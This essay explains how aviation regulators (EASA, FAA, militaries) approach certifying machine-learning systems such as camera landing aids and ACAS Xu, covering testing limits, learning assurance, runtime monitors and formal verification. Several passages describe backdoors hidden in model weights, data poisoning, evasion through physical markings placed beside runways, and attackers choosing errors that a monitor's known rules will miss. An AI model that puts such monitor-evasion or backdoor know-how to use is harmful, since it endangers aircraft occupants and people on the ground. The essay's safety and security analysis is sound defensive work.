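Suppose a horn must sound if the wheels are up below 500 feet. The developers link this requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and those lines to tests. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough here: wheels up at 400 feet (horn), wheels down at 400 feet (silence) and wheels up at 600 feet (silence).

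Reviewers also trace code back to requirements, and developers must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement. This helps security too, because a hidden function in ordinary software would show up as code with no matching requirement.

### Why learned models do not fit

A neural network that finds runways contains no code specific to runways. It runs the same short multiplication routines on every image, so one image can exercise nearly all the code, and a code coverage test reveals almost nothing. A backdoor in the weights adds no code, so a reviewer can't find it by reading the code. Nobody can break "find the runway" down into rules about pixels, so the training images have to serve as the detailed requirements.

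Part of the old certification method still works for a frozen model, meaning one whose weights no longer change. Such a model normally gives the same output for the same input, and engineers can check that the aircraft's computer uses the right weights in its calculations, but they cannot trace why those weights are the right ones.

The obvious alternative is to test the model until everyone is satisfied. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, the testers need enough hours to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

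e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/λ

For a target of one failure per billion hours, the required flight time T is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century. A single failure during that time raises the total to about 4.7 billion hours. If the model is retrained, the count restarts from zero.

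Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about ordinary software in 1993. Regulators never relied on testing alone for the most critical software, and DO-178C does not assign software a failure rate. The billion-hour figure applies to the whole system, and a disciplined, traceable development process is supposed to keep programming errors out. Much of that process is missing for a learned model, so testing has to supply more of the evidence than it can.

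Simulators can supply more hours, but only in conditions that someone thought to simulate. The formula also assumes that future flights will resemble the test flights, and an attacker can make them differ.

### The European approach, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in describing what could replace the missing evidence. Its main guidance is a concept paper on machine learning, which reached Issue 02 in March 2024. The paper is not binding, but EASA can apply it to individual projects while formal rules are in preparation.

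The applicant first classifies the system by how much authority it has. The landing examples below are invented.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The pilot, using information from the AI | Outlines the runway on a screen |
| 1B | The pilot, with help in choosing | Recommends breaking off the approach |
| 2A | The AI does preset tasks under the pilot's oversight | Steers along a path the pilot chose |
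| 2B | The AI and the pilot reassign tasks as they go | Takes over the speed in a gusty crosswind |
| 3A | The AI, with a person monitoring remotely | Lands a cargo drone |
| 3B | The AI alone | Lands a cargo drone with nobody watching |

These levels measure only how much authority the system has. A Level 1 display can still cause deaths if it is wrong and the pilot follows it in fog, so the applicant also has to assess the severity of a failure in the usual way. At first, EASA will not accept models trained on labelled examples if they need software level A or B. It will accept models trained without labels only at level D.

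EASA also rules out assurance-level reductions for items in the AI part of the system. In a conventional design, engineers can sometimes develop a component to a lower level because an independent one backs it up. On a plain reading, EASA's rule means a manufacturer can't use a level C model for a function whose failure would be catastrophic, even if it adds a good monitor.

Next, the applicant defines the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is approved to work. EASA asks for a broad definition for the whole system and a more detailed one for the model. For a landing aid, the broad definition might be paved runways in daylight, and the detailed one would include the range of brightness and the runway's width in pixels.

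The operating domain determines what data the applicant has to collect. Five kinds of light, four of weather, ten distances and six types of runway make 1,200 combinations, so 100 pictures of each would come to 120,000. EASA expects the training, validation and test data to represent the operating domain accurately, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The agency also wants the applicant to keep the datasets independent and be able to trace their origins.

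The 1,200 combinations probably will not include a pattern that an attacker places beside the runway. The manufacturer could argue, perhaps correctly, that such a runway lies outside the approved domain, but the aircraft could not detect this.

EASA uses learning assurance to replace the trail from requirement to code, which a trained model lacks. The applicant must show, with suitable confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model can handle new data and disturbances. In the W-shaped process the paper describes, developers verify the trained model, convert it for the aircraft's computer and verify it again. The second verification matters for security because rounding the model's weights during conversion can activate hidden behaviour.

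Part of the argument concerns the gap between a model's error on the data used to develop it and its error on everything else:

error in operation = error in development + generalisation gap

If a model is wrong on 0.2 percent of its development images and the applicant can show that this rate will rise by at most 0.3 percentage points in operation, the total should be at most 0.5 percent. EASA warns that such figures are averages. An error of 0.5 percent could mean one bad frame in 200 on every approach, which a simple filter would remove, or every frame wrong at one airport in 200. An attacker would try to find such an airport or cause the same failure at another.

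Engineers and accident investigators need detailed explanations of how a model behaves, while a pilot needs one short enough to use during an approach. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose decision-making nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Taken literally, this would exclude most deep networks. EASA is more flexible and accepts that it may not always be possible to understand a model's internal workings.

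The concept paper addresses residual risk through measures such as limits on use or a monitor that can override the model. Under the paper, these measures cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment or the information-security evidence. For example, an applicant who has not studied evasion cannot rely on the monitor instead.

After approval, the operator must record data and watch for signs that the original assumptions no longer hold. The model must not keep learning in flight. Developers retrain it on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change, which also prevents the kind of poisoning that corrupted Microsoft's Tay while it was in use.

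### From guidance to law

EASA began turning the concept paper into rules on 10 November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. The notice proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI but does not connect them to the rules for particular kinds of aircraft or work. A second proposal is to make that connection. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned it for 2026.

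Comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. As of 10 September, EASA had not responded to them or published its second proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Until it does both, manufacturers have to agree with EASA on the evidence for each project.

The guidance has moved ahead of the rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 and models that learn by trial and error. Andrew Mitchell of the Spanish flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve anything at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, or at Level 3B until 2050.

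The EU's AI Act affects aviation rules indirectly, since most of it does not apply to aircraft. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future rules on AI safety components must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. One of those requirements, Article 15, calls for measures against data poisoning, evasion and "confidentiality attacks" where appropriate. Model extraction fits the last of these reasonably well. If EASA carries Article 15 over faithfully, European aviation law will name more of the threats to a model than Section 1512 of the US defence act does.

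*EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The date does not apply directly to a landing aid, but it may reduce the pressure on EASA to finish its work.

### The American roadmap and a shared standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap sets out principles and plans but does not list the required evidence. It separates "learned" AI, which the developer freezes before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and it proposes starting with low-risk uses to build experience. It relies heavily on industry to write the detailed standards.

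EASA and the FAA agree on freezing the model and on starting with less critical functions. However, EASA writes of "human-AI teaming", while the FAA warns against describing AI as if it were a person. This difference in wording could affect who is held responsible for a mistake, although EASA also holds the human user accountable at Level 2.

For a manufacturer, the bigger difference is that EASA has written down many of the questions it will ask. An American applicant is freer to propose a method but has less warning of what the FAA will reject. The FAA has moved further on conventional cybersecurity. In August 2024 it proposed a permanent rule on protecting aircraft systems and networks, to replace the conditions it had been writing separately for each new design.

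A joint standard could give American and European regulators a common approach. The American body SAE calls it ARP6983, and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Their working groups formed in 2019, and the standard was still a draft in 2025. Its first version concentrates on models trained on labelled examples and frozen before use. Without a recognised standard, a company selling in both markets may have to make the same argument separately to each regulator.

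### Whether the security rules cover extraction and evasion

Aircraft makers already follow a security process called DO-326A in the United States and ED-202A in Europe. They identify ways someone could interfere with the aircraft's systems, judge how severe the effect would be, add protections and test whether these work. European certification rules have required such an assessment for new large aircraft designs since 2021, and EASA applies the same guidance to systems that contain AI.

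The process covers "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction". This includes malware and forged data, so replacing a model's weights or altering its video feed is clearly within scope. The usual definition excludes physical attacks and jamming. A printed sheet placed beside a runway to make a computer go wrong is a physical object that touches no electronic interface, so a manufacturer could argue that this kind of evasion falls outside the process.

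In its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to identify threats specific to machine learning, document their protections and verify that these reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It names evasion, poisoning and what it calls "oracle" attacks, in which an attacker probes a model with queries. EASA tells applicants not to treat oracle attacks only as a threat to intellectual property, because they can also help attackers prepare for extraction or evasion.

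EASA's example of a check for poisoning is weaker. It suggests using a technique called STRIP before the model enters service. STRIP blends an image with many others and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant, as it would if a trigger in the image were controlling the answer. Because STRIP examines images rather than the model's weights, it can expose a backdoor only if a tested image contains the trigger, perhaps because the attacker left such images in the training data.

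The concept paper states that no known protections work in all cases, and that an AI system's security may decline faster than that of other aircraft equipment. This is a problem for an industry that keeps aircraft for 25 years and treats each software update as a change that must be certified.

A separate set of European rules, Part-IS, covers organisations rather than aircraft. It took effect on 16 October 2025 for aircraft designers, manufacturers and airports, and on 22 February 2026 for airlines, repair firms, air-traffic services and others. Each organisation must manage the information-security risks that could affect aviation safety, including those from its suppliers, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Senators Banks and Gillibrand proposed the same time limit for large Pentagon AI contractors.

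Part-IS probably applies when hackers steal a landing model from its designer's server, but only if the theft could affect safety. A company that sees the loss as purely commercial might not report it. Since an attacker who has the model's weights can test attacks on it in private, regulators should presume that the theft of a safety-related model does affect safety. Part-IS offers much less protection once a working unit is for sale second-hand, because the buyer may not be an approved organisation.

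The rules may still change. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the new AI rules, lists Part-IS among the regulations to be amended.

### A landing aid with a runtime monitor

Suppose a company wants approval for a camera-based landing aid for use in daylight with at least five kilometres' visibility. The aid only informs the pilot, so it is Level 1A. A false position would reduce safety margins, but the pilot can see the runway, so the company classifies the failure as major and develops the software to level C. EASA could accept that, but it would not at first accept the same model steering the aircraft down through fog, where a false position could be catastrophic.

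The company adds a runtime monitor, a simpler component that checks the model's answers and blanks the display if an answer looks wrong. The monitor is ordinary software, so engineers can trace every line of its code to a requirement.

| What the monitor checks | Fault it catches | Error that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| The picture is bright and sharp enough | Fog, glare or a dirty lens | A clear picture of a false marking |
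| The four runway corners fit the runway's known size | One misplaced corner | All four corners shifted together |
| The position changes as the motion sensors predict | A sudden jump | A slow drift |
| The height agrees with the radio altimeter to within 15 metres | A large height error | A smaller one, or a sideways error |

If the model gives a dangerously wrong position on a share m of approaches, and the monitor catches a share c of those errors, the share that reaches the pilot is

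undetected errors = m · (1 − c)

With one error in 1,000 approaches and a monitor that catches 99 percent of errors, the pilot sees a false position once in 100,000 approaches. But the 99 percent is hard to prove. To be 95 percent confident of it, the company would have to see the monitor catch about 300 errors in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05). At one error per 1,000 approaches, that would take 300,000 approaches, as many as testing the complete system directly.

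The company will therefore insert artificial errors into recorded flights and count how many the monitor catches. This saves a lot of flying, but the result holds only if real errors resemble the artificial ones. An attacker who knows the monitor's rules will choose errors that pass them, so the 99 percent figure no longer applies.

A monitor still limits how much harm an attacker can do. On a standard 3-degree approach, a height error of 15 metres moves the touchdown point by 15/tan 3°, or about 290 metres. Halving the tolerance would halve that distance. But a radio altimeter measures height above the ground directly below, which may be a ditch or an embankment short of the runway. With a tighter tolerance, the monitor would therefore also blank the display more often when nothing is wrong.

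The monitor's data sources also need protection. If the monitor checked the model against satellite navigation instead of an altimeter, spoofing could make it reject a correct position.

For the security evidence, the company should assume that an attacker has the weights, since anyone may be able to buy a used unit. A red team with the weights and the monitor's rules could search for the largest error that the monitor fails to catch. If the team can place false markings that move the touchdown point by 250 metres without an alarm, the company could restrict the aid to runways with that much length to spare. It would have to include that restriction in the assurance case as a condition of use.

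### What mathematicians proved about ACAS Xu

An alternative to endless testing is to prove how a system will behave. The best-known attempt involves ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid collisions. Its designers calculated the best advice for a vast number of situations and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes, which is too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes.

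Each network had 300 hidden units and took five inputs that described the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft. It scored five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict" (no turn needed).

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) searched for inputs that would make these networks break a stated rule. Once it is fixed which units output zero, the network is a set of linear equations that a computer can check exactly. Because 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, the program settled whether a unit was zero only when the answer depended on it. It either ruled out every combination, which proved the rule, or produced an input that broke it.

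| Rule | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, never advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| If a nearby intruder approaches from the left, advise a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, keep the score for "clear of conflict" within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
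| In the same situation, never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, broken by 35 |

These proofs are much stronger than test results because they cover every input in the stated range, including any an attacker might choose. A million test flights cover only a million of those inputs. Finding the broken rule is also useful, because ordinary testing might never have found the inputs that break it.

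But each rule concerns a single piece of advice, and avoiding a collision takes several pieces in sequence. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran studied whole encounters. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed at once and an intruder that flew straight, they found simulated encounters in which the early networks' advice ended in a collision. The 2017 proofs were correct, but nobody had proved the most important property, that following the advice throughout an encounter prevents a collision.

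The proofs also assume that the inputs are true, so they don't guarantee safety if an intruder broadcasts a false position. They assume exact arithmetic too, but an aircraft's computer rounds numbers.

The industry standard for ACAS Xu, published in 2020, kept the tables. Damour and colleagues (2021) proposed using a neural network wherever they could prove its advice acceptable, and the stored table elsewhere. This resembles a runtime monitor, except that the proof determines in advance where the table replaces the network.

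The method is hard to extend to a landing camera. Engineers can define "intruder straight ahead" as a range of distances and angles, but nobody can define "a runway is visible" as a range of values for each of thousands of pixels. Verifiers can prove that small changes to a particular picture do not matter, as they did for some images from Airbus's taxiing prototype, but each proof covers only that picture and slight variations of it.

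### Military airworthiness

Civil rules don't cover most military aircraft. Armed forces approve their own, using similar engineering but with more freedom to accept risk. The US services choose the airworthiness criteria that apply to each aircraft from a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C. Britain set up an independent Military Aviation Authority in 2010 after the review of the Nimrod accident.

The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, is an example of this freedom. AI models trained by trial and error first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DARPA. Civil approval of that many changes would normally take far longer.

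The Air Force could accept this because safety did not depend on the AI. Conventional software kept the aircraft within set limits and could return control to the ordinary flight system. Two pilots on board could also return control with a switch, and DARPA said they never had to use it during the dogfights. Operational F-16s already have a related safeguard that takes control from a human pilot who is about to hit the ground.

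Combat drones have no pilot aboard to take over. Two American prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025. The Air Force's design separates flight-control software from mission software, so a manipulated mission model should not be able to stall the aircraft, though it might still send the aircraft to the wrong place.

With no crew to protect, the danger to people on the ground depends largely on where the drone flies:

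expected deaths per hour = crash rate × people killed per crash

If a drone crashes once every 10,000 hours, and a crash on an empty test range kills 0.001 people on average, flying there causes an average of one death every 10 million hours. Over a town where each crash kills one person, the same drone causes one death every 10,000 hours. An airworthiness official can therefore approve an immature model for the range long before anyone should approve it for the town.

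The calculation assumes that the drone stays where the official expects. If an attacker can steer it off the range by deceiving its camera or navigation, the figure calculated for the range no longer applies. A boundary check in conventional software would help if it doesn't use the same camera or satellite signal. Even then, airworthiness approval covers only whether the drone is safe to fly. Weapons testers are responsible for assessing whether its model can tell a tank from a painted lorry.
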